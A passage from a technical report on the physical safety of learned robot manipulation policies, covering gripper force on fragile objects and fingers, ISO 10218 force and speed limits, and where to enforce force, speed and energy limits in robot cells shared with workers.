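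Thubron reports the second allegation, that a robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, an article for the technology site TechSpot. According to Mike Kalil, the blow narrowly missed an employee.

Figure AI denies the claims. It told reporters that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his allegations in court. No court had examined the evidence when Bloomberg Law covered the suit, three days after it was filed. Gruendel is asking for damages and a jury trial.

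It is unclear whether a learned policy produced either motion. DDG describes Figure's control system, Helix AI, as designed to learn from demonstrations, which would make it a learned policy. But Thubron attributes the gash to a malfunction and does not say whether Helix, a remote operator or a test program was moving the arm. Impact tests usually use deliberate blows at a chosen speed, so they measure how hard a machine can hit, not how hard it hits under its policy. If the alleged forces are right, an F.02's motors can far exceed any force limit for the human body, and only the robot's control and safety functions can keep it within those limits.

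## Checking grip force and the risk of crushed fingers

The gripper applies its own force, separate from the arm's, to whatever is between its jaws, which can be a worker's finger. The most detailed tests of how hard learned policies grip are about damage to objects, but they also show whether a policy varies its grip at all, which matters for fingers too.

### How a position target becomes a squeeze

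Most learned policies send the gripper a target opening rather than a force. The gripper's controller then behaves like a spring, as in an arm under impedance control. If an object stops a jaw short of its target, the jaw pushes on the object with a force proportional to the remaining distance.

*ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) uses a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the default in two popular simulators. At that stiffness, a jaw that stops 1 mm short of its target position pushes with 1 N.

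A policy could hold an egg gently by setting the jaws' target position a millimetre or two inside the shell. It seldom learns to, because developers usually reduce the recorded gripper positions to two labels, "open" and "close", before training. "Close" then means the same fully closed target for every object, so the force depends on the object's width and the motor's strength, not on how fragile the object is. In the simulated Franka gripper, an egg 45 mm wide stops each jaw about 22 mm short of closed, which would produce 22 N if the simulator did not cap the force at 20 N. A walnut, which is 24 to 33 mm wide, is squeezed less hard, at 12 to 17 N.

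### A damage threshold for each grasp

Both simulators treat objects as rigid, so even an egg can't break, and Park and colleagues work out the damage after the run. They count a grasp whenever both jaws touch the object for at least 0.2 seconds, and record where the jaws touch, in which direction they press and the largest force they sustain. They then use finite element software, which divides an object into small pieces and calculates the stress in each, to simulate squeezing the object at the same place until it meets a damage criterion. The force at that moment is the threshold for that grasp, and a run is unsafe if any grasp exceeds its threshold.

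An egg counts as damaged when its shell starts to crack, a boiled potato or strawberry when 1% of its volume deforms permanently, and a cup when any spot on its wall deforms permanently. Park and colleagues took the material data from published tests and assumed that soft silicone pads cover the jaws.

The tests covered ten policies in SimplerEnv, a simulator with a small WidowX arm, and twelve in LIBERO, with 12 runs for each policy and object. The table combines the SimplerEnv results for all ten policies. The damaging forces are medians over the grasps that the software could solve, mostly from both simulators.

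| Object | Damaging force per jaw (N) | Completed (%) | Completed without damage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 5.1 | 45.0 | 0.8 |
| Cherry tomato | 11.0 | 73.3 | 65.0 |
| Walnut | 63.5 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| Boiled potato | 8.2 | 60.0 | 0.8 |
| Strawberry | 6.4 | 55.0 | 9.2 |
| Plum | 32.3 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Small paper cup | 1.8 | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| Plastic portion cup | 1.6 | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| Yakult bottle | 17.0 | 70.0 | 68.3 |

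Excluding the walnut, plum and bottle, which the grippers rarely damage, the policies completed 48.3% of runs, but only 13.5% without damage. They moved the egg successfully 54 times and the potato 72 times, but each came through undamaged only once. The policy CogACT completed the egg task in 11 of 12 runs and cracked the egg every time.

The gap is wider in LIBERO, where the policies completed 12.3% of the runs but only 1.9% without damage. That result rests on fewer successes, about 106, because five of the twelve policies never completed a task. The portion cup was an exception. π0 kept it intact in six of its seven successful runs in LIBERO, while all the policies together kept it intact in two of 28 successful runs in SimplerEnv. Park and colleagues explain that the force the cup withstands depends strongly on where the jaws hold it.

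"Damage" includes some mild cases. In the tests that Park and colleagues used to check their egg model, half an eggshell broke at roughly 35 to 50 N, far above the 5 N at which the model predicts a first crack on the inside. The recorded forces on eggs were typically two to four times that threshold, or about 10 to 20 N, so most of these eggs would probably have had a hairline crack but would not have burst. Park and colleagues justify the strict criterion by citing US grading rules, under which any crack disqualifies an egg from normal sale. Damage to the paper cups is less doubtful, because the typical force on them was six times their threshold.

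### Commands that hardly vary

Park and colleagues also examined the gripper commands directly, to separate the policies' outputs from the controller's settings. They switched off the simulators' rounding of each command to open or closed, so the policies could output intermediate values. The commands still clustered at the two extremes, with much the same distribution for an egg as for a walnut. While the jaws were touching an object, the commands stayed near fully closed.

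For every grasp they analysed, Park and colleagues found a range of gentler closing commands that would have lifted the object without damaging it.

The safe success rate depends on the assumed controller stiffness. Park and colleagues rescored the recorded grasps with the forces halved and doubled to approximate a softer or stiffer controller. In SimplerEnv, the share of runs completed without damage rose to at most 24.9% with half the force and fell to 3.6% with double. Most of the rise came from the strawberry, whose damage threshold was close to the recorded forces. Even with half the force, about half of the successful runs damaged the object, so the assumed stiffness affects the size of the gap between the success rate and the safe success rate but does not explain it.

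### Retraining with a force for each object

Park and colleagues then tried to teach one policy to vary its grip. They took Bridge, a collection of about 53,000 demonstrations, and used the language model GPT-5.6-Luna to identify, from the instructions, objects that a full-strength grip could ruin. In 8,836 demonstrations, a sixth of the total, they replaced the "close" label with a target opening calculated to produce a suitable force. When they had estimates of both the force needed to lift an object and the force that would damage it, they chose the midpoint.

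They trained QwenGR00T, the most successful policy in SimplerEnv, on the new labels. The next table converts their percentages into runs out of 12.

| Object | Completed, before | Without damage, before | Completed, after | Without damage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cherry tomato | 12 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Boiled potato | 11 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Strawberry | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Small paper cup | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
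| Plastic portion cup | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All six | 51 of 72 | 10 of 72 | 28 of 72 | 18 of 72 |

The share of runs completed without damage rose from 13.9% to 25.0%, while the share completed with or without damage fell from 70.8% to 38.9%. Seven of the eight additional damage-free runs were with the potato. The egg and both cups never survived. For the cups, Park and colleagues blame the dataset's instructions, which mostly use the word "cup" without distinguishing paper from plastic.

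To check whether the retrained policy had simply learned to grip everything more weakly, Park and colleagues gave both versions a slippery ice cube, which needs a firm grip. The retrained policy closed almost as far as the public version (94% against 96% of full closure) and succeeded in seven runs instead of six, so it seems to distinguish between at least some objects. However, the comparison is imperfect because the public version had also learned from a second dataset and with a different training method. These differences may explain part of the lost success.

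Nobody has yet confirmed these results by squeezing objects with a physical robot. The method also does not cover drops and impacts, or estimate how the same grip would affect a person.

### A finger between the jaws

A real gripper can be much stronger than the simulated ones. Robotiq's *Specifications* (2019) gives a grip force of 20 to 235 N for the 2F-85, a widely used two-jaw gripper, and 10 to 125 N for the wider 2F-140. For the smaller Hand-E, Robotiq (2020) gives 20 to 185 N. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (Kang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists the Franka Hand, the real counterpart of LIBERO's gripper, at 30 to 70 N, so even its weakest setting exceeds the simulator's 20 N cap.

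A finger between two jaws cannot recoil, so the clamping limits for the hand and fingers apply. These are 140 N of force and, depending on the spot, 190 to 300 N/cm² of pressure. If a gripper fingertip 5 mm wide presses across 10 mm of a worker's finger, the contact area is 0.5 cm².

| Gripper | Highest rated force (N) | Share of the 140 N limit | Pressure on 0.5 cm² (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotiq 2F-85 | 235 | 168% | 470 |
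| Robotiq Hand-E | 185 | 132% | 370 |
| Robotiq 2F-140 | 125 | 89% | 250 |
| Franka Hand | 70 | 50% | 140 |

The 2F-140's full force is below 140 N, but its pressure of 250 N/cm² exceeds the limit for the more sensitive parts of the hand. An integrator would have to limit the grip to 95 N to stay at 190 N/cm² with this fingertip. With a fingertip 2 mm wide, the limit would be 38 N, which even the Franka Hand could exceed.

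A gripper's rated force may overstate the force on a finger. On a support page from January 2026, Robotiq argues that the maximum grip force cannot be used for validation, because soft tissue damps the transfer of force. Its engineers followed Annex N of ISO 10218-2 and closed a Hand-E gripper on a force sensor with springs and damping material that imitate a hand. At full speed and force, the sensor measured less than 140 N, although the gripper is rated at 185 N.

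This evidence is useful, but Robotiq sells the gripper, reports no pressure, and limits the result to the standard rubber-covered fingers. The explanation is also incomplete, because damping in a soft material lowers a short force peak but does not reduce a steady squeeze. If the reading is right, part of the rated 185 N probably comes from the momentum of the closing jaws or from tests on rigid objects. An integrator who fits custom fingertips, as many do, has to repeat the measurement.

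The crude labels make this easier in one respect, because a policy that only opens and closes the gripper leaves the force to a gripper setting. One series of measurements at that setting therefore covers every run. A policy trained to choose a force for each object needs testing at the highest force it can command.

The timing varies from run to run. In the example cell, a "close" command may be based on an image 0.6 seconds old, which is long enough for a worker to put a finger between the jaws. Both the 2F-85 and the Hand-E open wide enough to fit a finger.

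### Whether the arm's safety functions cover the gripper

The arm's safety functions will usually fail to detect a pinched finger. The jaws push on it from opposite sides with equal force, so the forces cancel and the torques in the arm's joints hardly change. Monitoring the arm's speed does not help either, because the jaws can close while the arm stands still. A protective stop halts the arm but may not free the finger, because the jaws may stay shut to keep the robot from dropping what it is carrying.

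ISO (2018) is a technical report on end-effectors, meaning grippers and other tools at the end of an arm. If a gripper's maximum force exceeds the safety limits, the report advises integrators to reduce the grip force and monitor that it stays below them. Either the robot or the gripper may provide the safety function. If a separate controller moves the gripper, the integrator has to consider how both the arm and the gripper stop, and the emergency stop has to cover both. The report also suggests sensors that disable the gripper when somebody touches it or comes close, and couplings that yield above a certain force.

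Those were recommendations, but the revision of ISO 10218-2 incorporated the report, according to *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, a page by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation. The 2025 edition covers end-effectors in its chapter on safety requirements, with clauses on their shape and surfaces, on protective devices and safety functions, and on tool changers. A separate annex on end-effectors is only informative, while the annex on how reliable safety functions must be is normative. So if a cell depends on a grip-force limit to protect fingers, the limit has to be a safety-rated function. A force value that the policy's computer sends to the gripper would not be enough, because the same software could send a higher one.

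Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) reports that the new edition spells out requirements that the old one only implied. ISO's guide to applying the new edition was still a draft in March 2026.

### Hands with many fingers

Humanoid robots often have jointed hands, and the guidance fits these less well. The 2018 report has separate headings for grasping, vacuum and magnetic grippers, but none for jointed hands. A hand still counts as an end-effector, so the general requirements apply, but it has far more places to trap a finger than a pair of jaws, including the gaps between finger segments and between the fingers and the palm. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) finds that leading commercial designs are converging on 20 to 22 independently driven joints.

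A robot finger pushes most weakly at its tip, so a modest fingertip force can understate how hard the hand can squeeze. Pei's examples of fingertip force include about 22 N for the hand of the humanoid Robonaut 2 and 34.4 N for the research hand DexCo. The same torque at the base joint produces twice the fingertip force halfway along the finger and four times the force a quarter of the way along. For DexCo that would be about 138 N, almost exactly the clamping limit, and several fingers can close on a person's hand at once. The motors in the other joints may reach their limits earlier, so 138 N is an upper estimate for one finger, and the actual force would have to be measured.

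Such measurements are not yet routine. Pei concludes that completing a task does not show that a hand behaved correctly physically, and proposes that researchers report force and damage as well as the outcome. Without those figures, an integrator would have to test a hand at each gap and in many postures, which takes far more tests than a two-jaw gripper needs.

### Grippers that control force directly

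Another approach is to let the policy command a force instead of a jaw opening. Kang and colleagues built a two-jaw gripper for about $150 that applies 0.45 to 45 N. Many commercial grippers cannot grip that lightly. The 2F-85 applies at least 20 N, four times the typical threshold for an egg, so by Park and colleagues' measure it could not hold one safely, whatever the training labels.

Kang and colleagues avoid two-valued labels by recording force during the demonstrations. The operator squeezes two finger rings attached to a motor, and the system measures the squeeze and reproduces it at the robot's gripper. A slower network moves the arm and triggers the gripper to close. A faster one then sets the grip force more than 30 times a second, using a wrist camera and touch sensors on the fingertips.

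Force is also easier to learn than width for soft objects. A cherry tomato that has softened for two days looks the same but needs a different gripper opening to be held firmly. In tests on six real tasks, workable forces were 0.9 to 1.8 N for a potato chip, 2 to 5 N for tofu and 0.5 to 7 N for picking up a cherry tomato. With 30 runs per task, the fast network held the object without slipping or damage in 59.4% of runs when it commanded force and 36.1% when it commanded position. Slowing the network to five updates a second cut the success rate from 60.0% to 26.7% in a separate test on three of the tasks.

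Adding the method to π0.5, a VLA, also raised success at picking up cherry tomatoes from 20% to 90%, and at moving liquid with a dropper from 20% to 50%. The remaining failure rates of 10% and 50% are still high for a factory. After calibration, the gripper's average force came within 7% of the command at 1, 5 and 10 N, but Kang and colleagues did not test contact with people.

The 45 N ceiling matters more for finger safety than the learned control does. Under the friction rule that Park and colleagues use, two jaws with a friction coefficient of 0.5 need about 10 N each to hold 1 kg, a heavier load than the one in the example cell. Tripling that force to allow for acceleration gives about 30 N, still below the ceiling. On the narrow fingertip considered above, 45 N would press a finger with 90 N/cm², less than half the strictest limit for the hand. A weak motor provides this protection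 even when the policy closes the jaws at the wrong moment. However, 45 N is the top of the range that Kang and colleagues calibrated, not a certified maximum, so an integrator would still have to measure the motor's force at full power.

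## Choosing where to limit force and speed

An engineer can limit force and speed in the policy, in the motion controller that carries out its commands, or in the robot's safety controller. A limit close to the motors depends less on what the network has learned, but it takes less account of the task.

### Policies with force or touch input

TaF-VLA, the touch-based model from the previous group of force-aware VLAs, needed a large set of paired measurements to connect touch images to contact forces. Huang and colleagues built a machine that presses the same shape onto a touch sensor and a force sensor at the same moment and records about 100,000 paired frames an hour. They collected more than 10 million frames with six different touch sensors. They then trained an encoder, the part of the network that processes the touch images, to produce similar codes for a touch image and the force measured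 with it. The encoder takes in a short history of images because one still image is not enough to identify a changing force.

The encoder never outputs a force in newtons. Huang and colleagues chose this design because explicit force estimates worked less well on new sensors, but it leaves a safety engineer with no number in the network to compare with the 140 N limit for a pinned hand. The touch sensors also record only one image every 33 milliseconds, while the force on a pinned hand in the example cell peaks after about 17 milliseconds, so the peak can fall between images.

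Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared VLAs with and without force input in *Contact Harness*. They trained each model on 50 simulated demonstrations per task and ran it ten times on each of six tasks, which included stacking cubes, wiping a surface and inserting a peg. For each run, they took the highest force sustained for at least 0.2 seconds. The table gives the median over runs, averaged over the tasks.

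| Policy | Completed runs (of 60) | Pegs inserted (of 10) | Typical peak force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 28 | 0 | 7.8 |
| π0.5 with force input | 37 | 1 | 10.0 |
| ForceVLA | 41 | 2 | 11.3 |
| CompliantVLA-adaptor | 26 | 0 | 9.6 |

Policies with force input were more successful but pressed slightly harder. Much of that increase is probably harmless, since a policy that presses a pen properly onto a board exerts more force than one that misses the board. All of these forces are small compared with the limits for people. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that force input alone makes a policy gentle.

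### Training with a cost for unsafe behaviour

Developers can also penalise unsafe behaviour during training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, used constrained reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training in which a policy collects rewards for progress on the task and costs for unsafe steps. The training looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those that satisfy

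E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ b

Here cₜ is the cost at step t, γ is a factor just below 1 that gives later steps less weight, b is the permitted cost, and E is the average over many runs. In practice, the training algorithm subtracts the cost times a weight λ from the reward, and raises λ when the average cost is too high.

The robot had to find and pick up objects in simulated homes. Violations included getting stuck in a corner, hitting an obstacle it had seen earlier, damaging fragile items next to the target, and touching a hot stove, and each counted as 1. The comparison method, FLaRe, uses reinforcement learning without a safety constraint.

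| Task | Success, FLaRe (%) | Success, SafeVLA (%) | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2 | 86.5 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2 | 92.8 | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5 | 63.7 | 43.4 | 8.1 |

SafeVLA's constraint cut the total cost over the three tasks by 83.6% and raised average success from 78% to 81%. A simpler variant of FLaRe, which builds penalties into the reward, cut the cost by only about half and lowered success to 71%. The cost counts unsafe events and does not measure force. With SafeVLA, it still averaged about 8 per run when the task combined finding and picking up an object.

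Suppose somebody trained the policy in the example cell the same way, with a cost equal to the number of newtons above the limit, and the average excess was 1 N per run. Every run might exceed the limit by 1 N, which hardly matters, or 99 runs in 100 might stay below the limit while one exceeds it by 100 N. Both policies satisfy the constraint equally well. If the arm places a cup every ten seconds, the second policy would exceed the limit by 100 N about 29 times in an eight-hour shift. The average also covers only the scenes used in training, which may not include a worker leaning in from an unusual side.

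Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, make the same criticism, that constraints on expected cost leave "occasional but critical violations". They replace the average with the worst moment of a run. Their safety value for a state is

V(s) = max over policies of min over time of γᵗ ℓ(sₜ)

where ℓ is a safety margin that turns negative when the robot breaks a condition. If V is negative, every possible continuation ends in a violation. A second network estimates this value for each state and action. Where it estimates that the robot can stay safe, the training rewards only progress on the task, and elsewhere it rewards only the return to safety. Across five test environments, the average cost was 57% lower than with SafeVLA and the success rate was 0.13 higher.

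This comes closer to a limit, but V is an estimate. The margin ℓ comes from a vision-language model that rates camera images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is touching it. An image may show the robot touching a person's forearm, but it hardly shows whether the robot is pressing with 60 or 160 N. After training, nothing checks the policy's commands. For this reason, *VLSA* (2025) objects to relying on reinforcement learning alone and proposes a separate constraint layer that needs no training. Fan and colleagues' retraining on safety labels has the same limitation.

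Training can still prevent some unpleasant contacts with the worker. But an engineer who has to show that the force on a hand stays below 140 N cannot do so by showing that training lowered the average force.

### Capping the push in the motion controller

The motion controller can limit the force whatever the policy commands. The steady force of a push equals the stiffness K multiplied by the gap between the arm and its target. If the controller moves the target back whenever the gap exceeds a distance d, the steady force cannot exceed K × d. The controller must also cap the stiffness for this limit to hold.

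The same cap limits the arm's speed in free air, as long as the controller's damping resists all movement of the arm. The arm stops accelerating when the damping force equals the spring force, so its speed cannot exceed K × d / D, where D is the damping. The next table applies this limit to the example cell, with an effective mass of 9 kg and just enough damping to prevent overshoot.

| Stiffness (N/m) | Largest gap (cm) | Largest steady push (N) | Highest speed in free air (m/s) |
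|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 140 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 | 57 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 32 | 0.17 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 140 | 0.52 |
| 2,000 | 2.3 | 46 | 0.17 |

A gap of 14 cm keeps the steady push on a pinned hand at 140 N, but if the worker pulls the hand away, the arm can reach several times the 0.17 m/s speed limit. A gap of 3.2 cm satisfies both limits but reduces the push to 32 N. An engineer who needs more force has to limit the speed separately.

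Another option is to cut off movements based on the measured force. In Contact Harness, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general vision-language model, issues short movement commands, and the controller divides each one into small increments. Before each increment, the controller checks the force along each axis. If the force exceeds a soft limit and the increment would increase the force further, the controller drops that part of the movement.

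Shan and colleagues tested the system with and without this mechanism on four simulated contact tasks. With compliant control and the soft limit, it completed 38 of 40 runs, with a typical peak force of 9.7 N. With stiff position control and no limit, it completed 25 of 40 at 28.6 N. Because the comparison changed both the controller and the limit, it can't separate their effects. The success rates also partly reflect the force rule itself, since a run counted as failed if, for example, the force stayed above 50 N for 0.2 seconds. In a further test, the model received no force readings but the controller still used them. The typical force was 8.5 N, so the controller alone was enough to keep the force low.

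In Contact Harness, the vision-language model can raise the soft limit for phases that need more force, such as the final push on a plug. This suits the task, but the model could also raise the limit by mistake while someone's hand is in the way. A robot cell shared with people would need a fixed maximum that the model cannot change.

### A vision-language model that sets the stiffness

CompliantVLA-adaptor gives a model even more influence over the controller. About once a second, a vision-language model classifies the current phase as free motion, approach, contact or retreat, and suggests a stiffness for each direction. The VLA supplies new movements about three times a second. The controller runs 1,000 times a second and multiplies the suggested stiffness by a factor between 0.2 and 1, which falls when the measured force exceeds a threshold.

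Zhang and colleagues built the adaptor this way so that the fast controller, not the slow model, handles unexpected contact. Suppose the model outputs a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and the threshold is 30 N, the value they used in their tests. By lowering α, the controller can hold the push near 30 N until the gap reaches 15 cm. Beyond that, α is at its minimum and the force grows again, though at only 200 N/m. The 17 cm gap that a whole blocked chunk can produce in the example cell would give 34 N instead of 170 N.

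The 30 N threshold would be strict enough for most contact with people. It is below every clamping force limit in Annex M, and even on the exposed 0.3 cm² gripper edge it produces 100 N/cm², just under the strictest pressure limit, 110 N/cm² for the face. But it is above the 22 N that ISO's draft report allows for clamping that can happen any number of times.

In the simulated tests, Zhang and colleagues ended a run as a failure if the wrist force exceeded the 30 N threshold three times in succession. They tested three VLAs on eight tasks, such as opening drawers and inserting a peg. Under this rule, the average success rate was 9.86% without the adaptor and 17.29% with it, so more than four in five runs still failed with the adaptor. The best result for a single task rose from 54% to 76%.

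The adaptor also ran with π0.5 on a real Franka arm, which pushed a 3 kg box and wiped a whiteboard. The stiffness stayed between 800 and 1,000 N/m for the box and between 400 and 600 N/m for the board, and the force stayed within the threshold without sharp spikes. These two tasks show that the method works on hardware, but not how it would respond to contact with a person's hand.

The results from Shan and colleagues are less favourable to the adaptor. In their comparison, which did not use force to judge success, the adaptor completed 26 of 60 runs, while π0.5 without it completed 28. The adaptor's typical force was slightly higher (9.6 against 7.8 N), and its successful runs took about 240 seconds, compared with 37 for π0.5. Different tasks and training may explain part of the disagreement. Still, the adaptor's benefit seems to depend on judging success by a strict force rule, which stiff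 controllers often break.

The prompt also tells the model to choose the highest stiffness in free motion, when the robot is not supposed to touch anything. A worker's forearm is most likely to be in the way then, so the robot arm would be at its stiffest when it hit the forearm, and the fast controller would have to soften the arm after contact. The force reading comes from the wrist, so if the robot's elbow pushes against someone, the stiffness may not drop at all.

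### Energy budgets

Changing the stiffness during contact creates another hazard. A spring stretched by 10 cm holds 1 joule at 200 N/m and 5 joules at 1,000 N/m. If a model raises the stiffness this much while a hand is holding the arm back, the controller adds 4 joules without the arm moving. In the example cell, a pinned hand can absorb only 0.13 joules, the kinetic energy of 9 kg moving at 0.17 m/s, before the force reaches 140 N.

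Controllers can limit this with an energy tank, a number in software that tracks how much energy the controller may still add. The controller subtracts the work it does on the arm, and when the tank is empty it can add no more energy. Zanella and colleagues explain that, in the simplest version, the starting amount is an upper bound on the energy the controller can pass to the robot and its surroundings. The method does not depend on how the policy produces its commands. Zanella and colleagues also cite work in which a policy trained by trial and error learned to finish its task within such a bound.

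The simplest version is too strict for the example cell, because accelerating once to 0.17 m/s uses up all 0.13 joules. Designers therefore let the tank refill with the energy that damping removes from the arm. The starting amount then no longer limits the energy that may reach a person, and the designer must also account for energy stored in the controller's springs. One method that Zanella and colleagues review starts the tank at the safe energy minus the energy in all springs of fixed stiffness. Stretching a 1,000 N/m spring by 1.6 cm would use up all 0.13 joules, so the steady push could not exceed 16 N.

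A larger tank avoids this problem but gives less protection. Zanella and colleagues point out that a controller with a very full tank behaves as if it had no tank. It is still passive, which in control theory means the robot cannot generate energy without limit, but they criticise the common belief that passive means safe. A passive robot can still release a lot of stored energy in a dangerous burst, so some controllers also limit power, the rate at which energy leaves the tank. One recent design can tightly enforce either an energy limit or a power limit, but not both at once.

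Control barrier functions can enforce the same speed and energy limits by changing each command only as much as needed to keep the robot within a defined safe set. However, Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey of contact-rich learning that a single such function often stops being valid when contact begins or ends.

All of these methods usually run as ordinary software on the computer that controls the arm. A programming mistake, a changed setting or a faulty force reading can disable them, and normally nobody has assessed how often that happens. They also act too late to limit the force of the first impact unless the arm is already moving slowly.

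### Safety functions in the robot

Manufacturers build safety functions into the arm itself. *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) reports that the new edition of ISO 10218-1 requires more than 20 of them, while the 2011 edition required only a few. Nelson Shea is a compliance officer at the robot maker Universal Robots and chaired the ISO working group on collaborative robots. She wrote in May 2025 that every manufacturer still had gaps to close and that ISO would probably withdraw the old edition in spring 2027. An arm bought before then may lack some of the new functions.

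The usual safety functions limit speed, force, power, momentum and the space that the arm may enter. An engineer can calculate a setting for each quantity from the limits for a pinned hand. Each function misses some hazard, so a robot cell needs several.

| Quantity | Setting for a pinned hand in the example cell | What the limit misses |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.17 m/s | a steady push, and postures with a larger effective mass |
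| Momentum | 1.5 kg·m/s | postures with a small effective mass |
| Power | 24 W | a steady push by a stalled arm |
| Force | 140 N | the first impact, and pressure |

Momentum is mass times speed, so a fixed momentum limit lets the arm move faster in postures where its effective mass is lower. With an effective mass of 4.5 kg instead of 9 kg, the arm could move at 0.34 m/s, and ISO's model predicts about 197 N on a pinned hand. The momentum limit therefore needs to be combined with a speed limit. Power is force times speed, so an arm stalled against a hand delivers no mechanical power however hard it presses, and only a force limit can end that push.

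The speed limit also has to account for the speed of the robot's base. Nelson Shea writes that manufacturers must now explain how to apply an arm's speed limit when an extra axis, such as a rail, carries the robot. A rail moving at 0.10 m/s would use up more than half of the 0.17 m/s limit.

To detect collisions, the arm's controller calculates the torque that each joint should need for the current movement, compares it with the measured torque or motor current, and treats the difference as an outside force. When that force exceeds a threshold, the arm stops or backs off. The threshold has to be larger than the errors in the calculation, or the arm will stop when nothing has touched it. A learned policy makes those errors harder to predict because it may pick up an object of unknown weight, and each kilogram not included in the controller's calculation looks like about 10 N of contact force.

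Detection can reduce the first peak only if the robot reacts quickly enough. Suppose the arm in the example cell hits a pinned hand at 0.5 m/s with a detection threshold of 50 N. In ISO's model, the force reaches 50 N after 1.3 milliseconds and 280 N, the limit for a short impact, after 8.2 milliseconds. The controller therefore has about 7 milliseconds to detect the contact and stop the arm. Stopping 9 kg from that speed in 7 milliseconds takes roughly 640 N of braking force at the gripper, more than the motors of a light arm can usually supply. At 1 m/s, the controller has only about 3 milliseconds.

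Collision detection therefore mostly protects against what follows the first peak, and the speed limit has to keep the peak itself low enough. The collision tests by Kirschner and colleagues also suggest this, as all four arms exceeded 280 N near the base even at speeds from ISO's formula. Detection thresholds and reaction times differ between arms, so an engineer has to take them from the arm's safety manual and confirm them by measurement. The engineer also has to find out whether the arm backs off after a stop or stays in place, because a braked arm can keep a hand trapped.

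These functions don't change when a developer retrains the network or raises its playback speed. They are also usually the only limits in the cell with a known performance level, a grade for how rarely a function fails dangerously.

### Which body part sets the limit

The safety controller measures the arm's speed and force but can't detect which part of the worker the arm will touch, so it has to apply the strictest limit among all the body parts the arm could reach. The engineer can exclude a body part only if the layout of the cell keeps it out of reach or a safety-rated sensor reliably detects its position. The policy's cameras don't meet this sensor requirement, because nobody has assessed how often the network fails to detect a head.

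Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a Franka arm. Without tracking, the face sets the limit, and ruling out a trapped head raises it only from 0.10 to 0.15 m/s. The arm could move more than ten times as fast with a system that recognises less sensitive body parts and also rules out trapping. They add that most industrial cells don't use such systems, partly because the technology isn't mature enough and partly because small firms prefer simple, cheap setups.

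The table applies the argument to the example cell, using the speed limits calculated earlier. The last column is the time to move a cup 80 cm to the tray at constant speed.

| What the arm can reach | Body part that sets the limit | Speed (m/s) | Time for 80 cm (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, and it can pin any part | face, pinned | 0.08 | 10.0 |
| Everything, but it cannot pin anything | face, free | 0.14 | 5.7 |
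| From bench height to the shoulders, and it can pin a hand | hand, pinned | 0.17 | 4.7 |
| From bench height to the shoulders, with no pinning | chest, free | 0.65 | 1.2 |
| Hands and forearms only, with no pinning | forearm, free | 1.25 | 0.6 |

Keeping the worker's head out of the arm's reach doubles the permissible speed, and then ruling out pinning almost quadruples it. The engineer could keep the head out of reach by limiting the arm's height and adding a transparent screen that stops the worker from leaning over the trays. The height limit must also cover the elbow, because a seven-joint arm can raise its elbow to head height while the gripper is at the bench.

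Pinning cannot be ruled out everywhere, since the gripper has to go down to the tray. But the speed limit can vary with height if the safety controller allows different speeds in different zones. Suppose a 15 cm gap above the trays is enough to keep a hand or forearm from being trapped. The arm would then travel 15 cm up and 15 cm down at 0.17 m/s, and 50 cm across at 0.65 m/s. This would take about 2.5 seconds instead of 4.7.

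That gain shrinks when the worker is moving. If the worker reaches towards the arm at 1 m/s, the forearm's limit drops from 1.25 to 0.25 m/s and replaces the chest's as the strictest. The same movement then takes about 3.8 seconds. An engineer who assumes the worker is still would choose a speed more than twice as high as the limit for a moving worker.

The body part with the lowest limit can also differ between speed and force. Between bench height and the shoulders, the pinned hand sets the speed limit, but the abdomen has the lowest limit for a steady push, at 110 N compared with 140 N for the hand. If a shelf is close behind the worker, the arm could trap the abdomen against it, so the force limit has to be 110 N. Clearing the space behind the worker is less disruptive than slowing the arm.

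This calculation uses the permitted space rather than the policy's paths, so it still holds after retraining unless the gripper, the load or the permitted space changes.

### What a limit does to the policy behind it

A limit in the controller protects the worker from the policy's commands, but it also puts the robot into situations missing from the training data. There is little evidence on how VLAs respond, so most of what follows is inferred from how the policies work, supported by a few measurements.

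The motion controller has to keep commanded speeds slightly below the safety controller's limit, so that the safety function acts only in emergencies. Suppose the policy outputs a one-second chunk of actions that moves the arm 50 cm, at 0.5 m/s, while the safety controller allows 0.17 m/s. If only the safety controller enforced the limit, it would stop the arm on nearly every movement. Slowing the commands to 0.15 m/s, for example, avoids these stops.

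If the controller limits the arm to 0.17 m/s while the targets keep advancing at their original pace, the target is 33 cm ahead of the arm after one second. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and without a cap on the gap, the arm would then push with up to 330 N on whatever stopped it. The controller can keep the gap small by playing the targets more slowly. The one-second chunk then takes about 2.9 seconds, and its last movements rely on images almost three seconds old, unless the robot plays only part of each chunk.

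Force limits can leave the arm stuck. A policy that receives only the current image has no record of having pushed against the same obstacle for ten seconds. It may output nearly the same movement again, varied slightly by the random starting noise, and the arm will press up to the limit each time. If the obstacle is a worker's hand, the arm could push on it repeatedly, or continuously, at the highest permitted force. A sensible controller would back off after a second or two of blocked movement and call for a person.

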